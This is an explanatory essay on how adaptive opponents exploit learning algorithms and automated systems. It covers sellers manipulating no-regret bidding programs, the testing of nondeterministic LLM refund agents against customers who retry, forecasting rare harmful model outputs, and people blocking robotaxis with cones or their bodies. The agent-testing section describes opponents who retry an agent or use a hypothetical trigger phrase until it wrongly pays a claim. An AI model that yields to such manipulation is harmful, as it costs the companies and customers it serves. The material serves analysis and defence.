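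Suppose the space is worth 1, the program can bid 0.3 or 0.8, and the seller starts with a reserve of 0.3, then sets each later reserve equal to the program's last bid. If the program bids 0.8 every time, it earns 0.2 per round. A bid of 0.3 would have lost every round except the first against the reserves the seller actually set, so the program's regret is zero. But if the program had bid 0.3 from the start, the reserve would have stayed at 0.3 and it would have earned 0.7 per round, which is 5,000 more over 10,000 rounds.

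Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to measure this loss. Let $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ after the learner has played $a_1$ to $a_t$. In terms of payoffs, policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \dots, a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right]$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned if it had played $a$ from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. In the example, ordinary regret is 0 and policy regret is 5,000.

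They also proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. With ten actions, the one a learner is most likely to choose first has a probability of at least 0.1. The opponent in the proof pays 0 in every round if the learner starts with that action, and 1 in every round otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner earns on average at least about 1,000 less than if it had started with a different action. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all actions pay the same. The proof covers every learner, including one that plans ahead, because no learner has information about the opponent before its first move.

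Few real opponents would keep responding to a single move forever. Arora and colleagues showed that a simple change restores a guarantee if the opponent reacts only to the last $m$ rounds. The learner plays each action for a batch of rounds and treats the batch's average payoff as a single result. In the auction example, a batch of twenty bids of 0.3 might lose the first round, when the reserve is still 0.8, and earn 0.7 in each of the other nineteen. The average is 0.665, compared with 0.2 for a batch of 0.8 bids, so the program can discover that low bids keep the reserve low.

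The guarantee is weak over short periods. For EXP3 with batches, the bound on policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. With ten actions and an opponent that remembers one round, the main term in the bound is about 0.51 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.11 after a million. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether another method could do much better.

### A seller who knows the learning rule

A seller can exploit a program that uses a common type of learning rule, even without reacting to what the program does. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies "mean-based" learners, which rarely pick an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Hedge, EXP3 and several other standard methods are mean-based.

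In the example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer's program has the value before it bids and keeps separate totals for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 0.25 per round on average, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

Now suppose the seller accepts only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item free for the first 6,000 rounds and at a price of 1 after that. The program bids 1 during the free period, whatever the value. It then keeps bidding 1 until its losses have used up the earlier gains:

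| Value | Share of rounds | Payoff while free | Payoff at a price of 1 | Stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.75 | After round 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | −0.5 | At the end |
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 | Never |

The seller collects 1 in each of the 2,000 rounds after the price rises, and then in half of the last 4,000, for a total of 4,000. The program gains 1,500, half of what it would have gained at a fixed price of 0.25. Its regret guarantee still holds. For instance, when the value is 0.5, it ends with zero, the same as if it had never bought.

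Braverman and colleagues proved that by offering more options, the seller can bring its revenue as close as it likes to the full value of the item, which is 6,000 in the example. Each option gives the item away for a time and then charges 1, and the free periods start at different times. As the program's gains from one option run out, it moves to another that has just been free. The seller can write the whole schedule in advance, without knowing how often each value occurs or seeing any bids.

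The program keeps overpaying for thousands of rounds because it cannot determine whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. If it reacted strongly to every bad run, opponents could easily mislead it in other ways.

A program can partly defend itself by never bidding more than the item is worth. The seller can still gain by starting with a high reserve and lowering it later. In the example, the seller accepts bids of 0.5 from the start but bids of 0.25 only after round 4,000. When the value is 1, the program keeps bidding 0.5 to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total profit while the lower one was losing. The seller earns 3,500, less than the 4,000 from the free-item scheme but more than any fixed price would bring.

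Braverman and colleagues modify the learner so that the seller can't earn noticeably more in the long run than with the best fixed price. They run a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each value and let each copy also act as if its value were one of the lower ones. In the free-item scheme, the copy for a value of 0.5 would learn that the copy for 0.25 had done better by stopping at round 8,000, and would imitate it.

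These results show what a seller could do, but there is little evidence that sellers do it. Braverman and colleagues cite research finding that most bidders on the search engine Bing behaved as if they had low regret, which is consistent with both the vulnerable learners and the modified one. They have only anecdotal evidence that sellers change reserve prices over time when there is a single bidder.

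### Swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to other two-player games. They compared an opponent's winnings with the Stackelberg value, what it could get by publicly committing to its best policy, as the Los Angeles police do in ARMOR's model. An opponent can get very close to this value against essentially any low-regret learner by playing that policy every round and waiting for the learner to respond.

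They found that the opponent can't get more if the game is zero-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has low swap regret. Because poker is zero-sum, a poker program that learned by Hedge would be safe from this kind of manipulation.

Swap regret looks separately at the rounds in which the learner used each action, and asks whether some other action would have done better in those rounds. If $f$ is a rule that replaces each action with another (or leaves it alone), swap regret is

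$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big]$$

The difference from ordinary regret is clear in a game that Deng and colleagues used, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell and one of the learner's payoffs set here to 0.1:

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

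The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the opponent plays top for 5,000 rounds and then bottom for 5,000, against a learner that picks the action with the highest total:

1. While the opponent plays top, the learner plays left. The totals for left, middle and right reach 500, −5,000 and 0.
2. The opponent switches to bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so after 500 more rounds its total is down to 0.
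3. The learner switches to right and stays there. Middle would pay 1 per round, but its total is still −4,500 and gets back to 0 only at the end.

The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, or about 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner earns zero overall, and no single action would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its swap regret is 4,500, because it would have earned that much more by playing middle every time it played right.

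A learner with low swap regret would correct the mistake much sooner. One design runs a copy of Hedge for each action, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner used that action. The copy for right starts with no losses recorded against middle, so it soon recommends middle. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, a bound that Hartline gives limits swap regret to about 0.096 per round, several times the bound on Hedge's ordinary regret.

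Even a little swap regret can give an opponent a large gain. In one of Hartline's games, the learner loses only a small amount $\epsilon$ per round by playing the action the opponent wants. If the learner's average swap regret is $r$, the opponent can get up to $r/\epsilon$ more per round than the Stackelberg value. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.005$, the opponent can gain up to 0.5 per round.

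Low swap regret also doesn't imply low policy regret. The program that always bid 0.8 had no swap regret, because bidding 0.3 would have lost almost every round against the reserves the seller had set. The seller earned 0.8 per round, no more than it could have earned by announcing a permanent reserve of 0.8. Low swap regret limits the opponent to what it could get by openly committing to a strategy, which may still be a large share of the gains.

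### Newer learners that resist manipulation

*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) describes bidding methods for auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The methods gradually adjust bids in whichever direction would have raised earnings. They guarantee both that regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ and that a strategic seller can't earn more from them on average than the best possible sales mechanism would bring.

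Groups of learners need more protection. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) presents a method that gives several learners low swap regret and prevents a single strategic opponent from manipulating them as a group. However, the method has to compute an equilibrium in every round, and Hartline notes that no fast way to do this is known for general games. The method may therefore be impractical in large markets. Hartline adds that when players have private information, as bidders usually do, low swap regret alone isn't enough to prevent manipulation.

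*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both the learner and its opponent earn more when the learner can be manipulated. The best learning algorithm therefore depends on the game as well as on the opponent.

### Language models in repeated games

A language model with frozen weights can also adapt during a repeated game, because the text it reads includes the results of earlier rounds. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several models on repeated choices among actions. In many of the tests, including some with adversarial payoffs, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round fell. But GPT-4, then an advanced model, failed to achieve this in some simple cases. The models tested are now old, and the results, unlike Hedge's bound, don't cover untested situations.

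Low regret wouldn't make a language model safe from manipulation either. Park and colleagues explain the good results by showing that, under certain assumptions about training, a model would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds a random amount to each action's total and picks the action with the highest result. This is one of the mean-based methods that the seller in the auction could exploit. To fix the failures, Park and colleagues trained models directly to reduce regret. They proved that, for a simplified model, such training can lead to another standard method, follow-the-regularized-leader, which *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* also lists as open to manipulation.

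*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models played against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them. They detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, though they adapted less well than people. Fast adaptation might help against a seller who raises the price after a free period.

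These scores are not evidence of low regret. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A program that always cooperates with a cooperative opponent therefore has a regret of 2 per round. A learner with low regret would almost always defect. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it would soon get 1 per round instead of 3, so selecting for low regret would produce a worse player in this game.

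### Steering the learner

Deng and colleagues show that an opponent can predict a mean-based learner's next move fairly accurately from the total payoff of each of the learner's actions. The opponent can also calculate how its own moves will change these totals, and plan a sequence of moves that leads the learner toward the actions the opponent wants.

The secret draw gives less protection as one action's lead grows. With ten actions and the learning rate for 10,000 rounds, an action that leads all the others by 200 has more than 5,000 times the weight of any other, so Hedge picks it more than 99.8 percent of the time. A seller can create such a lead by making one bid very profitable for a few hundred rounds.

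The update rule can therefore be predictable even though each action is random and the policy keeps changing. Hedge does almost as well as the best fixed action against payoffs that were not designed with the rule in mind, but an opponent who can foresee how the program will learn can exploit it. Hiding which rule the program uses would help little, because the same pricing schedule works against every mean-based learner. A learner with low swap regret also follows a fixed rule, but in a two-player game without private information, an opponent would gain almost nothing in the long run beyond the Stackelberg value, even if the developer published the rule.

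## Testing agents that behave differently on each run

Companies use language-model agents to answer customers, change bookings and pay refunds. Such an agent can have a frozen policy and still handle a request correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Patrol schedulers randomize to make patrols harder for attackers to predict, but a refund agent gains little from being unpredictable. The variation also makes the agent harder to test, because one successful trial doesn't show what will happen next time. A customer who dislikes the answer can ask again and may get a different one.

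### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra, introduced a widely used test of this problem. An agent works for a simulated shop or airline. It has a written policy and software tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

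Each task runs several times. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, the estimated chance that $k$ new attempts would all succeed is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The benchmark's pass^k score is the average of this value over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 75 percent for $k=1$, 54 percent for $k=2$, 21 percent for $k=4$ and zero for $k=8$. The simpler estimate $(c/n)^k$ would give 32 percent for $k=4$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this simpler estimate is too high on average.

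In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o, completed about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent on all eight of eight attempts. Newer models do much better on the successor test, τ²-bench. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 90 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 82 percent on all three of three attempts, while GPT-5.2 completed 86 percent and 76 percent.

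The drop is larger on harder tests with more repeats. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 tasks 20 times each, in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs, but it succeeded every time on only 47.5 percent of tasks. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89 percent of tasks and every time on 11 percent.

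*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on auditing work, gives the scores for each $k$ up to eight:

| Model | One attempt | All of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 18% | 13% |

The curves flatten because tasks differ in difficulty. In Li and colleagues' test, Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on nearly half the tasks. If it had the same 66.5 percent chance of passing a run on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only 0.03 percent of them. Agents with the same average can also differ in consistency, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do in the table.

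Some recorded failures come from errors in the test. According to *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. The newest test in the family, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), avoids those tasks but is harder. It gives agents about 700 linked banking documents to search, and the best single-attempt score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 51.3 percent.

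An opponent who needs only one wrong outcome cares about the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts, which is 1 minus pass^k. With 20 attempts per task, Opus 5 failed at least once on 52.5 percent of tasks. Most of these failures would be useless to a cheat, though. Li and colleagues attribute 96.4 percent of them mainly to trouble with tools, such as failing to recover from an error message. Only 2 percent of these failures mainly involved a successful but wrong change to the records. That is about 0.7 percent of all runs, compared with about 2.9 percent for GPT-5.4. The simulated customers were cooperative, so the test doesn't show how often a dishonest customer could cause a mistake in their own favor.

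### Sampling and batching

Developers introduce some of the variation deliberately. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, then draws one at random, favoring high scores. It uses the same formula that PROTECT, the Coast Guard's program, uses for attackers' choices, with $1/T$ in place of $\lambda$, where $T$ is the temperature. When choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

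Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated customer's to 1, so the agent had to handle different wordings of the same request. Ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan can also cause variation, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines these separately from random sampling.

Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests can get different answers. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For instance, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

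In an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 identical requests to a language model at zero temperature produced 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. In September 2025 the company argued that the main cause was the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size, as Willison (2025) reports in *11th September 2025*. Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. After the company rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company later helped extend the method to reinforcement learning, so that a whole training run could be repeated exactly.

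Making answers reproducible slows down the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Making the whole batch reproducible cut the server's output by 56 percent. LLM-42 instead checks only the requests that need reproducible answers and redoes their work where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a way to schedule requests with less overhead, based on padding.

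### Replaying a failure

Let $x$ be everything an agent reads, including the tools' replies, and $r$ the random numbers it uses. With reproducible calculations, its behavior is a deterministic function:

$$y = f(x, r)$$

A developer who logs $x$, $r$ and the model version can therefore replay a wrong refund exactly, find the step where the agent went wrong, and check whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. The random numbers for future conversations should stay secret, as the online poker shuffles should have.

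But a replay covers only one value of $r$. The failure rate for a request is the share of possible values that lead to a wrong result, and a single logged failure shows only that this share isn't zero. Estimating it takes many runs with fresh random numbers. Using the same $r$ for everyone would make repeating a request pointless, as Lucas and colleagues found with image classifiers, but an opponent could still try other wordings.

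*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a company doesn't need to make every model call repeatable if it controls how the variation affects its official records. For example, an agent could word a refund email differently on each run while ordinary program code decided whether the customer was eligible.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

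$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is therefore about 0.1 percent. One failure in those trials would raise it to about 0.16 percent.

An opponent who can try $k$ times succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 tries give a 63 percent chance. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to offer real protection against such an opponent:

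| Trials without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Highest chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If the opponent gets as many tries as the tester ran trials, a test with no failures shows only that the opponent's chance of succeeding at least once is at most 95 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the tester needs to run about 300 times as many trials as the opponent has tries, again with no failures.

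The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of a few tasks are not. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an agent's average score on $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\overline{\rho(1-\rho)}}{N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's success rate on a task, $\tau^2$ is the variance of that rate across tasks, and the bar denotes an average over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which would make the result look almost three times as precise as it was. Similarly, 20 clean runs on each of 150 tasks make 3,000 runs, but for new tasks the safe bound is the one for 150 trials, or 2 percent.

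None of these bounds covers requests that an opponent selects. Suppose an agent always pays false claims that contain a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one ordinary request in a million. The agent would have a 99.7 percent chance of passing all 3,000 ordinary trials, but an opponent who knew the phrase would succeed on the first try.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even if the model refuses on almost every run. The highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and the researchers found that the rise is often regular.

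Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fits a straight line to $-\log(-\log Q)$ against $\log n$, and extends the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q$ by a constant factor. If $Q$ is 0.1 percent for 100 queries and 1 percent for 1,000, the factor is two-thirds, and the forecast is 4.6 percent for 10,000 queries and 13 percent for 100,000.

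To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

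A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to test further, but the margin is wide. If the forecast is 0.1 percent, an opponent with 1,000 tries has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding when the true figure is 0.01 percent, and will almost certainly succeed when it is 1 percent. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than sampling whole answers but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with whole answers, the forecasts were still accurate.

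The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues left out opponents who adapt to the model's answers.

### Checking every path in a small system

If the system is small enough, probabilistic model checking can give an exact failure probability and can cover adaptive opponents. The developer lists every state the system can be in and the probability of each move between states. A program such as PRISM then calculates the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

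Take a simple refund agent that responds to each message from a dishonest customer in one of three ways. It wrongly pays with probability 0.001, asks another question with probability 0.1, and otherwise refuses. If a refusal ends the matter, the probability $x$ of a wrong payment satisfies

$$x = 0.001 + 0.1x$$

so $x$ is about 0.11 percent. If the customer can start again after a refusal, the checker also looks for the customer's best choice. The best choice is always to try again, which gives

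$$x = 0.001 + 0.1x + 0.899x$$

The solution is $x = 1$, so a patient customer is certain to be paid eventually. If the company closes the case after three refusals, the probability of payment falls to 0.33 percent, whatever the customer does within the rules of the model.

This doesn't scale to a large language model, because the state includes everything the customer and the agent have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, and each could change the probability of every later action. A developer can group messages into a few types, but an opponent may find a message that makes the agent act differently than it does for others of the same type. It is more practical to check only the ordinary code around the model and assume that the model may request anything. If the code never pays more than \$50 without a person's approval, that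 limit holds however the model behaves.

### What regulators ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), developers of high-risk systems will have to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developers set in advance. The systems must also log events automatically, perform consistently, and resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The act doesn't prescribe a failure rate or a number of repeated trials, so a developer could choose a threshold that offers little assurance against an opponent who retries. An ordinary shop's refund agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

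Aviation regulators are much stricter, and generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Software certification therefore relies mainly on how engineers specify, write and check the code. These methods suit software whose behavior engineers can trace to written requirements, which isn't possible with a language model's weights.

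### What randomness costs each side

If an agent is deterministic, one trial shows whether it fails on a particular request. If it fails at random with probability $p$, an opponent needs $1/p$ tries on average to make it fail, but a tester needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher. Randomness therefore adds about three times as much work for the tester as for the opponent on each request. The tester also has to cover many requests, while the opponent needs only one that works.

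In 2024 a retail conversation in τ-bench cost \$0.38 for the agent and \$0.23 for the simulated customer. At those prices, 3,000 trials would cost \$1,830 and 300,000 would cost \$183,000. If an opponent made 1,000 attempts, the company would pay \$380 to run the agent. The opponent would spend only time, and could save that by having a program make the attempts.

The company can give its testers an advantage over an opponent by limiting retries. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, an opponent with five tries has only a 0.5 percent chance of causing a failure, while the tester can run as many trials as the budget allows. An opponent with 200 accounts would still get 1,000 tries if the limit applied to each account, so it has to apply to each person or payment card. Each unsuccessful try also gives staff a chance to notice the pattern, which they would not have if a deterministic agent failed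 on the first attempt.

Developers can also train an agent to succeed more consistently. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 52 to 61 percent of runs. Milletarì and Kundu found that the trained and untrained versions were almost equally likely to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, which suggests that training mainly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes. But on 28 of the 104 banking-support tasks, the trained version succeeded less often than the untrained one. Some of these declines were probably due to chance, but a developer would have to repeat the trials to find out which.

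## Robotaxis, people who exploit their caution, and remote human staff

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, stop when a person is close by, which protects the public but also lets anyone hold a car in place for as long as they like. A company can't limit how often people do this the way it can close a refund case after three attempts. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, has remote staff who respond to queries from its cars, so robotaxis also show how well human oversight works when people exploit a machine.

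### Cones, crowds and a man in Denver

In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed in a video how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise in San Francisco (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). A disabled car stayed put until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. On one outing the activists stopped a car from each company within 45 minutes. They told Mission Local that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. LAist reported that Waymo had only about 100 cars on the road at a time, so each cone took about 1 percent of them out of service.

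Neither company explained why a cone had this effect. The response looks like a repeatable error, since a human driver would get out and remove the cone, and developers can correct such an error in a later version. Stopping for a person, however, is right even when that person is exploiting the car's caution.

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo carrying three passengers, punched its windows and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The passengers called Waymo's support line, whose staff said they would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. A police report supported the passengers' account.

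In 2024, two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo and harassed her while the car waited for them to move. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a car and tried to open its doors, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his phone. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that another passenger was left helpless while someone vandalized the car.

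*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the clearest case of one person reusing the same trick. A man in Denver stops his car in front of a Waymo, places cones around the Waymo so that it won't drive off, and throws eggs at it. He did this seven times in October 2026 alone. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime, although Waymo put its costs at about \$2,000.

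The eggs are ordinary vandalism, which would work on any parked car, while the cones exploit how the car drives. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* describes another case, in which a man climbed onto a car in Los Angeles and pulled out parts of it. Better driving software would do little to prevent vandalism like this. It might help with the cones, but only if the car could tell a prank from real roadworks.

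### The yielding game

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to predict this kind of behavior. He compared crossing the street to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. But they can be nearly sure that a driverless car will stop if it has room to brake.

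Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once, gains nothing by waiting, and loses 100 in a collision. If the car fails to stop with probability $q$, crossing is worth

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - q\cdot 100 = 1 - 101q$$

on average. This is positive as long as $q$ is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Against drivers who fail to stop 2 percent of the time, stepping out costs the pedestrian about 1 on average. Against a car that fails once in 10,000 times, it gains 0.99, so a pedestrian who cares only about these payoffs will always cross.

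Greater safety therefore makes the car easier to exploit. Waymo advertises that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. This record is good for pedestrians, but it also gives them reason to expect that a car will stop if they step in front of it.

In ARMOR's Stackelberg games, the police gained by committing to a policy that attackers could observe. In the game of chicken, a player gains by committing not to yield, but a robotaxi operator has to commit to yielding. The Register (2016) explains that there is always a chance that a human driver will behave unpredictably or not see the pedestrian. That uncertainty deters people from stepping out.

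An operator could restore the deterrent by programming its cars to ignore pedestrians slightly more than 1 percent of the time. If people still stepped in front of the fleet 1,000 times a day, because they hadn't heard of the policy or were children, the cars would hit at least ten of them. Randomizing airport patrols, by contrast, only changes where officers stand. No operator could lawfully program its cars this way. According to Maclean's, some manufacturers had also promised to accept liability for collisions, which gives them another reason to avoid all contact with pedestrians.

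A fine could deter people without putting anyone in danger. In the example, a fine that amounts to a loss of 100 for the pedestrian would be enough if more than 1 percent of offenders had to pay it. The cars record their surroundings, so evidence is often available. However, the Denver case suggests that existing laws may not cover someone who only keeps a car from moving.

### Do people behave this way?

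The incidents show that some people know about the rule and use it, but not how common this is. Journalists report the dramatic cases, and nobody counts the pedestrians who step out a second earlier than they would in front of a human driver.

One early field experiment found little sign of the effect. In 2016 Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford reported on 67 people who met a car that seemed to have no driver, because the driver wore a costume that looked like a car seat. The pedestrians mostly handled the encounter smoothly, much as they would with any car. But they had never met such a car before and had no chance to learn that it would always stop. Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned this, so the experiment is only weak evidence against it.

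Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to be slow in city traffic, which is bad for operators, but he also thinks they could help make neighborhoods better for walking. A passenger trapped by an attacker gets no such benefit.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote workers, called "remote assistance agents", advise its cars but don't drive them or watch them continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a shared pool of agents. An agent looks at the scene and says, for example, whether a lane is closed or which path leads around an obstacle. The car's software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

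Companies differ in how much control they give these workers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows them only to offer information and advice (Aurora, 2026). Tesla, answering the same questions from US Senator Edward Markey, said its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

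Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests would overstate the cars' dependence, but Waymo could publish both that number and how many requests the cars resolve before an agent answers.

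### When help arrives in time

Human intervention can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The wait for a free agent counts toward the decision. Somebody must also have an effective action to take, or the left side is infinite.

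Waymo's remote agents answer far too slowly to prevent collisions. They take "a matter of seconds," and a car traveling at 25 miles per hour covers about 56 meters in five seconds, so the car itself has to brake for a pedestrian. Waymo likewise wrote in its letter to Markey that requests to agents are not meant for avoiding collisions.

Markey's office focuses on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to those abroad, where about half its agents work. The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research has found a limit for remote advice. The overseas centers add about 200 milliseconds to a round trip, which would matter a great deal to someone steering the car but much less to someone who takes several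 seconds to answer a question.

In the January attack, speed was not the main problem. The passengers recognized the danger at once and reached Waymo's staff while it was going on. But the staff would not move the car with a person nearby, and the passengers couldn't take the wheel. The table compares this case with others:

| Situation | Time until harm | Human response | Can it prevent the harm? |
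|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps in front of a moving car | A second or two | Remote answer in seconds | No |
| Cone on the hood of an empty car | Minutes, as traffic builds up | Technician, in ten minutes at best | Partly |
| Attacker blocks an occupied car | Possibly seconds | Support by phone; police arrived after six minutes | Not reliably |
| Stalled car blocks an ambulance | Minutes | Remote advice, or someone to move the car | Only if staff are free |

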